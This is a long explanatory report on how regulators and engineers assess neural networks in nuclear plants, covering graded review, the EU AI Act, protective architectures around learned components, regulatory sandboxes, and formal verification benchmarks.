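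The second factor is the monitoring's function, which may be to describe the equipment's condition, diagnose a fault or predict one. The third is the significance of a monitoring failure, such as an incorrect action or a malfunction. The fourth is the maturity of the technology, which may be proven or novel.

For example, suppose a plant adds a neural network that displays the health of a RISC-1 valve but keeps testing the valve every quarter. Although the valve is very important, the tests would still find most of what the network missed. If the plant then cancels the tests because the network predicts that the valve will stay healthy, the network's function has moved from description to prediction, and an error matters much more. The extra factors are useful because the valve's safety class is the same in both cases and would not reveal this difference.

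The four factors help a reviewer decide how closely to examine a scheme, but they don't set criteria for passing it. The NRC is working on some of what is missing. Iyengar describes a possible framework that would cover the autonomy, reliability and explainability of machine learning that monitors passive components (those with no moving parts, such as pipes). The agency is also developing criteria for monitoring check valves as an alternative to quarterly tests. A 2025 NRC report had already evaluated an anomaly detector that learns from sensor readings taken during normal operation.

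### A mock application

*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a practice review that the NRC arranged with two national laboratories to find out what a real one would involve. Argonne prepared a mock application for an AI system relevant to safety, and Sandia devised the evaluation.

The application concerned a system that purifies liquid sodium at an Argonne test facility. Some advanced reactors use liquid sodium as a coolant instead of water. Oxygen and other impurities in sodium can form solids that block narrow passages. The system passes the sodium through a cold trap, a vessel cool enough for the impurities to crystallise and stay behind. A program called PRO-AID monitors the sensors and diagnoses faults. Argonne researchers have also connected it to a language model that explains the diagnoses in words.

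PRO-AID uses a diagram of the pipes and instruments and a physics model of the system. Engineers calibrate the model with plant data and calculate the uncertainty of the model and the sensors. In operation, the program compares the model's predictions with the measurements and treats any difference larger than the uncertainty as a symptom. It then uses the symptoms to update the prior probability of each possible fault, and ranks the faults by their updated probabilities.

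Suppose the model predicts that sodium will leave a cooler at 150 degrees Celsius, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the sensor reads 158. Either the sensor is biased or the cooler is fouled and removing too little heat. A fouled cooler would also warm the cooling air less than the model predicts, but the air temperature is normal.

The same readings can lead to different diagnoses, depending on the prior probabilities the engineers set. Suppose a biased sensor would produce a given pattern of readings 90 per cent of the time and a fouled cooler only 5 per cent of the time. If the priors are 3 per cent for the sensor and 1 per cent for the cooler, the weights are 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027 and 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so the biased sensor is 54 times as likely. If the priors are instead 0.1 per cent for the sensor and 5 per cent for the cooler, the weights are 0.0009 and 0.0025, and the fouled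 cooler is more likely.

Sandia's evaluation had two steps. The first was to check whether the application was ready for review, using criteria from *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025). The model rates an AI system for a particular task on five criteria, each with four levels.

| Criterion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | Known on a similar task or broad benchmark | Measured on the actual task, with some estimate of uncertainty | Known in all relevant respects, including results with the people who use it |
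| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Main sources of bias identified, some measurements | Measured systematically, with limits of use explained to users | Measured comprehensively |
| Transparency | Black box | Users have a coarse idea of how it works | Users have a useful, approximate idea | Users have an accurate idea |
| Safety and security | Not considered | Basic protections | Broad protections, tested against misuse | High confidence in integrity and confidentiality |
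| Usability | No interface, or one for developers | Basic interface | Intuitive interface, tested with users | Interface adapts to the user and task |

An expert scores each criterion separately, and a system reaches a level only if it meets every requirement for that level. When Steinmetz and colleagues scored the language model GPT-4 for answering questions about nuclear science, it reached Level 3 for usability but only Level 1 for transparency. It could explain its answers when asked, but users had no access to its weights.

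A model can score highly for performance when its performance is well understood, even if it is poor. The other worked example is PhaseNet, a neural network that detects the arrival of earthquake waves in seismic records. A set of PhaseNet models reached Level 3 because tests on the right kind of data put their recall, the share of real arrivals they find, at 0.80 with an uncertainty of 0.05. A reactor protection system that missed a fifth of real dangers would be unacceptable, however precisely that figure was known. The levels are therefore reasonable for checking that an application is complete, but poor for deciding whether to approve it. Steinmetz and colleagues also acknowledge that the criteria are somewhat subjective and advise users to apply them flexibly.

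In the second step, the reviewers examined safety itself under the same five headings: how well the model performs, whether it might surprise users once deployed, whether it is correct, whether an attacker could subvert it, and whether people might misread or overtrust it. Vilim and colleagues group the resulting requests for information into three themes.

On methodology, the reviewers asked how Argonne had divided the data for training, tuning and testing, how the model performed on the test data, and how Argonne had verified the physics. They also asked how accuracy varied with each input and what happened when operators removed a faulty sensor. Their longest list of questions was about deployment, and included how to choose the detection threshold and prior probabilities, how to check that the stated uncertainty was right, when to recalibrate the model, and how its output would fit into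 maintenance procedures.

In the cooler example, suppose PRO-AID checks the temperature once an hour and the errors are independent and normally distributed. A threshold of two standard deviations, or 4 degrees, would produce about one false symptom a day. A threshold of four standard deviations, or 8 degrees, would produce one in nearly two years, but a fault would usually have to shift the temperature by about that much before the program detected it. The right threshold depends on how much harm an 8-degree error could do and how many false alarms the staff can investigate.

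Vilim and colleagues leave accuracy for future work, but they similarly conclude that the accuracy an AI system needs should depend on its effect on the safety of the whole system. They add that the best-performing model may not give the safest system.

As an example of such a derivation, suppose that a serious cold-trap fault occurs once in ten years and that the monitor misses it with probability *m*. Chemists also sample the sodium, but the samples fail to reveal the fault in time in one case out of twenty. If the two checks fail independently, damage occurs 0.1 × *m* × 0.05 times a year. If the plant can tolerate damage once in 10,000 years, *m* can be at most 0.02. Without sampling, the limit falls to 0.001. A monitor that detects 99 per cent of faults would therefore meet the requirement if the plant takes samples, but miss it by a factor of ten if it does not.

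The exercise is a limited precedent. PRO-AID relies on a physics model whose equations a reviewer can read, so it does not raise the hardest questions about deep networks, and it diagnoses faults without acting on the plant. The team expected to publish its report in early 2026. A March symposium listed in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* had a review of the draft on its agenda, but the final report does not appear to be public.

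### Grading in European law

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, also grades requirements by use, though far more coarsely. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. According to the Act's preamble, such components directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A neural network that could trip a reactor would very probably qualify as a safety component, but one that only schedules office work would not.

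Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. Suppliers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the Act suggests using redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Developers must guard against attacks such as tampering with the training data. If a system keeps learning in service, they must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

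None of these provisions sets a failure rate. Suppliers generally assess their own compliance for this category of use, so the Act adds to a nuclear regulator's review but could not replace it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The current consolidated text gives the binding date.

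### How much evidence, and of what kind

Critics can object that grading determines how much evidence an applicant must provide but not what evidence would be enough. An applicant in region four knows that the regulator will examine the application very closely, but doesn't know whether to run more tests, collect more data or attempt a mathematical proof. Article 15 has the same weakness, because a supplier cannot derive a numerical requirement from the word "appropriate".

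Much of the support for this objection comes from the regulators. CNSC, ONR and NRC acknowledge that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They consider testing alone unable to give significant assurance for most AI systems, and find that nuclear standards for AI do not yet provide enough assurance where the consequences are high. Dennis adds that without guidance, applicants and evaluators struggle to tell whether an application is complete.

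That uncertainty makes licensing more expensive. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, analysed more than 1,200 documents from the licensing of advanced reactors and found that exchanges of information, such as formal questions and audits, dominated interactions between applicants and the NRC. A novel technology with no agreed standard of proof would probably need more of these exchanges.

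Supporters make a good case for grading in less critical uses. Where people can check each output, or where an error does little harm, ordinary tests and operating experience may be enough, and grading prevents regulators from demanding more. For a monitor such as PRO-AID, engineers can work out a tolerable miss rate from the rest of the plant and test against it. Lamb records that industry representatives have asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and regulators work through trial cases together. These cases could gradually establish what reviewers accept. Britain has run one sandbox, although ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* does not represent a formal regulatory position, and the international RegLab project described by Nuclear News has a similar purpose.

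In region four, asking for stronger evidence does not help if nobody can estimate how often a network will fail, so a graded approach currently leads to much the same result as exclusion. However, a graded approach would admit the network as soon as someone found a convincing way to estimate its failure rate. CNSC, ONR and NRC suggest that, until then, confidence may have to come from the architecture around the AI component, with conventional equipment limiting what the component can do.

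## The view that conventional safeguards should surround the network

A neural network that fails in unpredictable ways may still be acceptable if its failures cannot hurt anyone. Some engineers want to surround the network with simple, verified equipment that limits what it can do. They would mainly have to prove that this equipment works, which the nuclear industry already knows how to do.

Two reports that ONR commissioned from Adelard, a British safety consultancy, develop the idea for nuclear plants. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) argues that engineers are very unlikely to gain enough confidence in an AI component itself, so the safety case must rest mainly on the system around it. According to ONR's summary of the research, nobody has yet found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but a wide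 range of nuclear applications could use AI alongside other technology. ONR also now sees signs that a suitable architecture could make some systems demonstrably safe enough.

ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), also by Adelard, had already proposed using monitors to reduce the trust that a learned component needs. It judged ONR's safety principles sound, but thought the accompanying guidance needed interpretation before anyone could apply it to AI. Progress since then has been slow. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) sets out three phases of work and places the industry early in the first, in which researchers identify the gaps. Adelard expects regulators to accept the first AI components in the second phase, for uses with modest safety demands.

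### Limiting the output

The simplest safeguard is a hard limit on the network's output. Suppose a network controls a cooling valve, and a mechanical stop keeps the valve between 40 and 60 per cent open. If engineers can show that the plant stays safe at every position in that range, however fast the valve moves, no output from the network can cause a hazard. Speed matters because, as Adelard warns, a network may respond too strongly to noise in its inputs and make the valve swing back and forth.

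The proof becomes harder with each extra output. One valve that moves in 1 per cent steps has 21 positions in this range, but six such valves have about 86 million combinations. Adelard therefore expects the method to suit only simple outputs or physically confined equipment, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

A hard limit also provides no evidence of how well the network performs. Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limit would be just as safe. British operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so they would have to show that the network is preferable to a conventional controller.

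### An independent protection system behind the network

Many useful outputs can be dangerous. A network that controls reactor power must be able to move the control rods, so the plant needs a separate protection system with its own sensors and no connection through which the network could change a setpoint or delay a trip. Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition* cites an established design principle that a less critical system must not modify the behaviour of a more critical one. The PUR-1 experiment used a similar arrangement in which the reactor's safety controls could override the learned model.

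Independent protection greatly reduces the reliability that the network needs. Suppose the plant can tolerate an unprotected excursion once in 100,000 years. Without a protection system, the network could cause a dangerous excursion no more often than that. With an independent system that fails once in 10,000 demands, the network could cause one every ten years. Engineers would still need evidence that the network meets that limit, but they can realistically gather it. Excursions with other causes also count toward the same limit.

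The Adelard route map also considers a network that can trip the reactor itself, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. If either the network or the conventional system can cause a trip, the network can only add trips, so the plant is as well protected as before even when the network misses a danger. If both must agree, a faulty network can block a trip that the reactor needs, so only the first arrangement is consistent with distrusting the network. That arrangement may trip the reactor earlier, but it also causes more spurious trips, so Adelard would still require some assurance of the network's reliability.

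### Checking the answer against rules or physics

A plant can also check each answer before using it. Nuclear News reports that participants in the international RegLab project suggested confirming AI output with fixed rules or physics models. Adelard describes a similar arrangement in which a decision tree or set of rules checks a deep network's decisions for safety.

For example, suppose a network estimates a reactor's heat output from many signals. The coolant carries away heat at a rate equal to its flow multiplied by its heat capacity and its rise in temperature. A flow of 16,500 kilograms per second, a heat capacity of 5.5 kilojoules per kilogram per degree and a rise of 33 degrees give 2,995 megawatts. If the check allows a difference of 2 per cent, it accepts a network estimate of 3,020 megawatts and rejects one of 2,850.

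The check cannot make the network more accurate, but it limits the error to about 60 megawatts. Designers need such a limit to calculate a setpoint, and they struggle to obtain one from the network alone. The limit is only as reliable as the flow and temperature measurements, and designers must add the errors in those measurements to it.

Cross-checks work best where an answer is hard to find but easy to test. A network might propose hundreds of fuel-loading patterns, and a conventional physics code could reject all but one. Adelard notes that such a network could be wrong most of the time and still be useful. Many other tasks, such as finding cracks in X-ray images of welds, have no simple check.

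### Handing over to a simple controller

A runtime monitor can intervene earlier than a protection system, and without shutting the reactor down. It measures how close the plant is to a limit. When the margin becomes too small, it disconnects the network and gives control to a simple, verified controller, which returns the plant to a safe condition. Control engineers call this a Simplex architecture.

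The monitor must act early enough for the simple controller to stop the margin from falling before the limit is reached. Suppose the margin, measured as a percentage of the limit, can fall by 0.5 per cent per second. The monitor checks it once a second, so it may take a full second to detect a problem. It then needs 0.2 seconds to process the reading and disconnect the network, and the simple controller needs another second to stop the fall. In those 2.2 seconds the margin can shrink by 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 per cent, so the monitor must act while the margin is still at least 1.1 per cent.

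A real threshold would need to be higher. If the measurement can be wrong by 0.4 per cent, the threshold becomes 1.5 per cent. If the fall can also accelerate by 0.1 per cent per second every second, the plant loses a further ½ × 0.1 × 2.2² = 0.24 per cent, which brings the threshold to about 1.7 per cent. The network can never use that last part of the operating range. Adelard says more generally that tighter limits make a network easier to monitor but remove some of the reasons for having it.

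The designer must also decide when to reconnect the network. If the monitor returned control as soon as the margin rose above 1.7 per cent, the plant could switch rapidly between the two controllers. The designer could prevent this by requiring the margin to recover further first, for example to 3 per cent.

Adelard expects most hand-overs to go to a person, because a conventional system is unlikely to be able to do an AI component's job. This view is probably too pessimistic for reactor control, where conventional controllers already do the job and a backup only has to reach a safe condition. It is more convincing for tasks such as interpreting images. A person is a poor backup where the plant changes quickly. In the example above, the threshold would have to be at least 15 per cent if an operator needed 30 seconds to understand the problem and respond.

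### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also reject inputs unlike the training data, since the network's measured accuracy is little evidence of how it will perform on them. For a network with only a few inputs, ordinary logic can easily do part of this job by checking that the pressure, temperature and flow each lie within the range the training data covered.

These range checks miss unfamiliar combinations. Suppose pressure and temperature normally rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be their distances from average, in standard deviations. A common type of detector calculates how far the pair lies from the training data:

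*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If the pressure and temperature readings are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, *D* is only 1.5. If the pressure is 1.5 above and the temperature 1.5 below, *D* is 6.7, and the detector would reject the combination even though neither reading is unusual on its own.

An image has too many pixels for this calculation to work well on the raw input, so some detectors apply it to the values computed by the network's later layers. Others use a second network, trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, and reject any image that it rebuilds badly. A third kind rejects an input if the network's confidence score is low or if small changes to the input alter the answer.

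Adelard advises engineers not to rely heavily on any of these methods. They all assume that training and operational data have the same distribution, and some reduce the accuracy of the network's predictions. Adelard also warns that a confidence value is at best an approximation, and that engineers should not treat it as a probability or use it in reliability calculations.

In one experiment on reactor data, researchers detected false data inserted into the signals with over 93 per cent accuracy and fewer than 1 per cent false positives, and could distinguish it from expected process anomalies. This looks better than the advice above would suggest, but detecting deliberate falsifications is a narrower task than recognising any condition missing from the training data. Even 93 per cent accuracy would be far too low for a plant's only defence against a dangerous input.

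Detectors also cannot flag conditions that the sensors do not measure. If debris partly blocks one fuel channel, the reactor's average flow and temperature may barely change. The inputs would then still resemble the training data, even though the safe response would be different. A detector is therefore a reasonable addition to range limits and independent protection, but a poor substitute for either.

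### The RegLab exercise

Regulators have begun to test these ideas on hypothetical systems. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) coordinates the RegLab project. An earlier pilot covered AI that plans maintenance autonomously and AI that writes safety documents, according to Smeatham and Sefta (2025).

The first full cycle examined anomaly detection in live plant data. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes the main workshop, held in Toronto in October 2025 with about 30 participants from regulators, plant operators, suppliers and technology organisations in Canada, France, Japan, Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

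The hypothetical system was meant to detect faults early, manage changing risks, schedule maintenance according to risk, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits. The last aim needs the strongest safeguards, because a missed fault is more dangerous once the operator has relied on the software and moved closer to those limits.

The International RegLab Project published its report in April 2026. Participants concluded that explainability alone is insufficient where the safety implications are high, and that defence in depth remains fundamental (OECD NEA, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*). This makes sense because an explanation may help a person notice a mistake but does not stop the mistake from affecting the plant.

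Participants also wanted representative, well-governed datasets and AI systems that give quantifiable justifications an auditor could check. They recommended working groups on standards for verification and validation, the practical boundaries of AI, and the use of defence in depth to manage the remaining risks. RegLab provides good evidence of what experts from seven countries would ask for, but it did not test whether any particular safeguard works.

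### The ONR sandboxes

Britain's two regulatory sandboxes were similar exercises. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that the 2023 pilot considered using AI to target plant maintenance and to operate robots in constrained spaces. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) recommended introducing AI in phases to build confidence and experience, and explaining its benefits over traditional technology.

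The second sandbox ended in March 2026 and involved more than 20 people from ten organisations, according to ONR (2026). It examined two uses of computer vision in more detail than the pilot had.

The first use was inspecting weld radiographs, X-ray or gamma-ray images that can reveal pores and other defects. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C supplied the examples. One AI component would separate defect-free images from those with defects, and another would decide which defects needed action. A qualified radiographer would review every image with an actionable defect, but would review the cleared images only periodically.

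ONR gives the target as a 90 per cent probability of detecting an actionable defect, at a confidence level of 95 per cent, which is the current industry standard. The trade magazine Operations Engineer put human inspectors' probability of detection at a similar level, around 90 per cent, in the structural inspections that the 2023 pilot considered. As with the ultrasonic screening tools, human review mainly guards against false alarms, so if the network clears a defective weld, the plant depends on its other layers of protection.

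ONR found that good manufacturing makes defects scarce, which leaves little data for training. Developers therefore need to decide early whether data from other applications or synthetic images would be appropriate. Testing also requires defects. To show a 90 per cent detection rate with 95 per cent confidence, the software must find at least 29 independent defects without a miss. The developers had trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so the tests could measure missed defects but gave little indication of how often the software would reject a sound weld.

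The second use was characterising nuclear waste, with examples from Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services. In one, a network would estimate how runny sludge was from video of falling drops, and give an operator a recommended fill level for a storage container. The preliminary target was to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. That would be very low for an automatic system, but qualified staff would make the final decision.

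In the other waste example, a network would pick out particular items from camera images, and a conventional gamma detector would then verify their radioactivity. The network currently detects about 80 per cent of the items, whereas the existing manual process puts no waste in the wrong category. The gamma detector is an unusually good safeguard because it measures a different physical quantity from the camera, but it checks only the items the network picks out. Missed items mainly take up extra storage space if they stay with the more radioactive waste, but the plant needs another check if they go with the less radioactive waste.

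Both uses involved narrow machine learning, in which a model learns one task from labelled examples and does not change afterwards. ONR found this easier to assure than general-purpose AI, partly because it is easier for a person to check whether a radiograph shows a defect than to validate the varied output of a generative model. It also suggested starting with strict controls and relaxing them if operating experience shows they are unnecessary.

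ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with existing British regulation. It cautioned that the findings rest on limited information about two uses and are not a formal regulatory position, and that an independent team would assess any real application. Neither use involved a network that controls or trips a reactor.

### How the safeguards themselves can fail

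A guard whose limit comes from a faulty accident analysis will let the network exceed the true limit every time. This risk is familiar from conventional protection, and a reviewer can trace the guard's written limit back to a requirement. Failures that do not cross any limit a guard could check are a harder problem. The Adelard route map grades the risk of using AI accordingly.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
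|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional guards or people can readily detect the failure | Low | Low | Medium |
| The failure is hard or impossible to detect | Low | Medium | High |

These are relative judgements, not calculated risks, but they show where safeguards around the network help least. Safeguards can easily block a command for an impossible valve position, whereas plant staff may rely on a plausible but wrong crack length for months.

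A guard may also share sensors with the network. If both read the same temperature sensor and it drifts 5 degrees low, both will treat an overheated plant as normal. Giving the guard separate sensors of a different type reduces this risk, though it adds equipment that the plant must maintain. Repeating a check with the same method helps less. In the 2021 ONR research on software that tracks objects in video, one of the better systems missed about 24 per cent of objects in individual frames and failed to track about 22 per cent of objects for most of the time they were visible. The similar figures suggest that the software often missed the same objects from frame to frame.

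Human supervision is the weakest safeguard in many of these designs. Adelard argues that it works only if operators can recognise when to intervene and still have time to reach a safe state. Otherwise, the operator may be there mainly to take the blame. If hand-overs are frequent and many of the monitor's alarms are false, operators may start to ignore real ones. Operators who rarely have to take over, and have seen the network succeed on easy cases, may trust it too much in a difficult case or after the plant has changed.

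Skills may decline as well. Adelard thinks operators need to be able to do the AI's task themselves, manually or with conventional tools, to take responsibility for its output. Adelard's route map mentions a slow loss of safety skills across the industry but leaves this out of the risk grades. RegLab participants shared this concern, and ONR wants safety cases to cover long-term skills, particularly where people make the final decision or where losing the AI system could affect safety.

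These warnings are based on expert judgement and experience with other kinds of automation, not on measurements of nuclear operators working with AI. They are still plausible, because people who rarely perform a task tend to get worse at it. A simple automatic controller reduces the danger by handling the first seconds of a handover, but operators may then have to run the plant without the network for days while engineers investigate. They would need regular practice at that, which would take up some of the time the network saves.

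## The view that the network itself can be proved safe

Safeguards can limit the harm a network does without giving anyone more reason to trust the network. Researchers in formal verification try to supply that reason by proving properties of the network itself. A trained network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, so a proof can cover every input in a range, including combinations that no test has tried.

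The earlier trip network has four inputs and 50 units, and no reviewer could trace its 301 numbers to a requirement, but an engineer could still write the requirement as a property. For every temperature, flow and neutron level in the operating range, the network must signal a trip above 16.6 megapascals and must not signal one below 16.4. A computer could check each of the network's formulas, of which there are at most 251,176. A successful check would show that the requirement holds, though not which weights make it hold. If the limit changed, the supplier could retrain the network and run the check again.

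### How a proof works

A network with one input and two units is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the input *x* lies between 0 and 1, the output is *y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 0.5), and *y* must stay below 0.6.

The method that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which carries a range through the network layer by layer. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the second's between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the second from the first puts *y* between −0.5 and 1, which does not prove that *y* never exceeds 0.6. The range is too wide because its upper end combines the first unit's output at *x* = 1 with the second's at *x* = 0, although both units receive the same *x*.

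Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, most naturally at *x* = 0.5, where the second unit switches on. Below that point, *y* = *x*, which runs from 0 to 0.5. Above it, *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases *y* is between 0 and 0.5, which proves the property.

Carrying the formulas through matters as much as the split. With plain ranges, the upper case still gives 0 to 1, and a tool would have to cut the upper half into six slices to bring the bound below 0.6. Slicing soon takes too much computation, since six slices for each of 12 inputs make more than two billion boxes.

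The leading tools therefore use sloping lines as bounds. For any α between 0 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never less than α*z*. For the second unit, *y* is therefore at most *x* − α(*x* − 0.5), whose largest value is 1 − 0.5α. This bound is 1 when α = 0, no better than before, but it falls to 0.5 when α = 1, so the proof needs no split. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) explains how the tool α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically and combines them with splitting. Graphics processors do these calculations very quickly.

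Solver-based search instead turns the network into a list of inequalities and asks a general-purpose solver for an input that breaks the property. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, give each unit a variable *r*, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. In the example, the second unit's output *z* must satisfy four conditions:

*z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *x* − 0.5, *z* ≤ 0.5*r*, *z* ≤ *x* − 0.5 + 0.5(1 − *r*)

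These force *z* to equal *x* − 0.5 if *r* is 1 and to equal 0 if *r* is 0. The solver searches for an *x* that makes *y* at least 0.6. It either finds one, which engineers can try on the real network, or proves that none exists.

### Why exact verification is hard

Exact verification of networks like these is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method needs an extremely long search in some cases.

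The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 for true or 0 for false, a unit that computes max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 0 when the statement "*a* or *b* or not *c*" is true and 1 when it is false. A network can have one such unit for each statement in a long list and add up their outputs. The total is zero only for an input that makes all the statements true. A few more units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Anyone who could always prove quickly that such a network never reaches zero could also solve these puzzles quickly, and computer scientists know of no way to do that.

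NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) tested verification tools on 100 of these puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all.

### What current tools can handle

The competition is growing. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in 1,182. It failed to give a correct answer to the other 209, about 6 per cent.

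| Benchmark | Weights and constants | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power-grid dispatch | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small image transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
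| Traffic-sign recognition | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

These results, from the winning tool, show that the number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solved all 18 problems on a classifier with 138 million weights, though some of those problems allowed changes to only a few pixels. It left more than a third of the problems unsolved on a transformer about 2,000 times smaller, even though each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its full range. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, use operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than max(0, *z*).

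The collision-advice benchmark, which has 45 networks of 300 units each, shows how much the tools have improved. When researchers first published its properties, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 each problem had a limit of 116 seconds, and the winning tool often needed about two.

The benchmark on aircraft parts is the closest to work that nuclear plants already do. Its networks use sensor data to estimate how long a component will last, much as a plant's condition-monitoring software might. Some properties require that a small sensor error change the estimate only slightly. Others require the estimate to move in the right direction as the readings change, or to stay within an expected range for given inputs. The 17 refuted properties are useful too, because each gives the developer an input that makes the network violate the property.

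Image networks are further from being provable, even when developers train them to make proof easier. One such network in the competition classified 83.5 per cent of small test images correctly. The winning tool, given up to 1,000 seconds per image, could also prove for only 66 per cent of the test images that the answer would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. This result would be a weak basis for approving a network that passes welds as sound.

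The reliability of a proof also depends on the tool that produced it. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. The most dangerous error is a false proof, and some benchmarks cannot reveal one. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's makers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that returned "proved" every time could have got the same score.

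Nuclear standards require control over development tools, and an assessor would have good reason to apply the same requirement to a verifier. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. An assessor would then need to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the verifier. Such proofs would matter even more for tools like Vibecheck, which came second with no recorded wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, so a conventional review of how people wrote the software would be poorly suited to it.

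### Following a controlled plant over time

A controller's output changes the plant, and the plant's new state becomes the controller's next input, so a property of the network alone cannot show that the plant stays safe. Reachability analysis covers the network and the plant together. It starts with every state the plant might be in and bounds the commands the network could give. It then uses the plant's equations to bound the states the plant could reach by the next control step, and repeats the process from there. If no dangerous state falls within the bounds at any step, the modelled plant is safe for the period covered.

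Suppose *T* is the difference between the coolant temperature and its target, in degrees, and the network removes half of it at each step, so the next value is *T* − 0.5*T*. If *T* starts between −2 and 2, it lies between −1 and 1 after one step and keeps shrinking. A tool that used plain ranges would subtract a correction between −1 and 1 from a difference between −2 and 2, and get −3 to 3. After ten steps it would report a range of about ±115 degrees, when the true range was ±0.002. Real tools avoid this by tracking formulas instead of plain ranges, but smaller excesses still build up with each step.

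In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) developed a version of this method for the 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which take up about 3 megabytes and replace more than 2 gigabytes of lookup tables. The researchers argue that engineers can rarely write a complete specification for a network but can say what the whole system must avoid, which in this case is another aircraft coming within 500 feet. This is a good reply to part of the case for exclusion, because a reachability proof needs only a list of dangerous states and a model of the plant.

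*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate competition that tested four tools for such proofs on 12 control problems. The controllers had at most about 1,000 units and 12 inputs, making them far smaller than the largest networks that tools can analyse in isolation.

One problem involved a small drone with 12 state variables, controlled by a network with three layers of 64 units. The drone had to settle close to a set height within five seconds, from any starting position and speed within 0.4 units of zero. A tool called CORA proved that it would in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the starting range into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting range was cut to a hundredth of its width.

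No tool proved the controller safe in the full version of a spacecraft-docking problem, although simulations suggest that it is. The range that CORA calculated grew too wide to prove safety, much like the ±115 degrees above. JuliaReach proved safety for half the range of starting speeds. In another problem, where a robot had to avoid an obstacle, CORA needed 412 seconds for an ordinary controller but only 2 seconds for one trained on ranges of inputs.

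Neither competition lists a reactor or steam generator among its benchmarks. A network that adjusts reactor power could easily be as small as the drone's, but it would have to run for much longer. The drone proof covers 50 control steps, while a reactor controller that acts once a second takes 28,800 steps in an eight-hour shift.

A proof need not follow every step. In the temperature example, every state between −2 and 2 leads to another state in that range, so the temperature can never leave it. The verification competition includes 12 such problems, on control tasks with two to six state variables. The winner proved six and refuted the other six. This approach looks the most promising for reactor control, although a realistic reactor model would have more variables and some very slow processes, such as the build-up of neutron-absorbing xenon in the fuel.

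### Proofs for power grids

Electric grids are a useful comparison for reactors because engineers know the governing equations well and a mistake can have serious consequences. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis were, to their knowledge, the first to verify neural networks for grids. Their networks predicted whether a grid would stay secure, for instance after losing a line. The researchers searched for small changes to the grid's state that would reverse the prediction, or proved that no such change existed within a given distance of the original state. They used test grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses, which are the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect.

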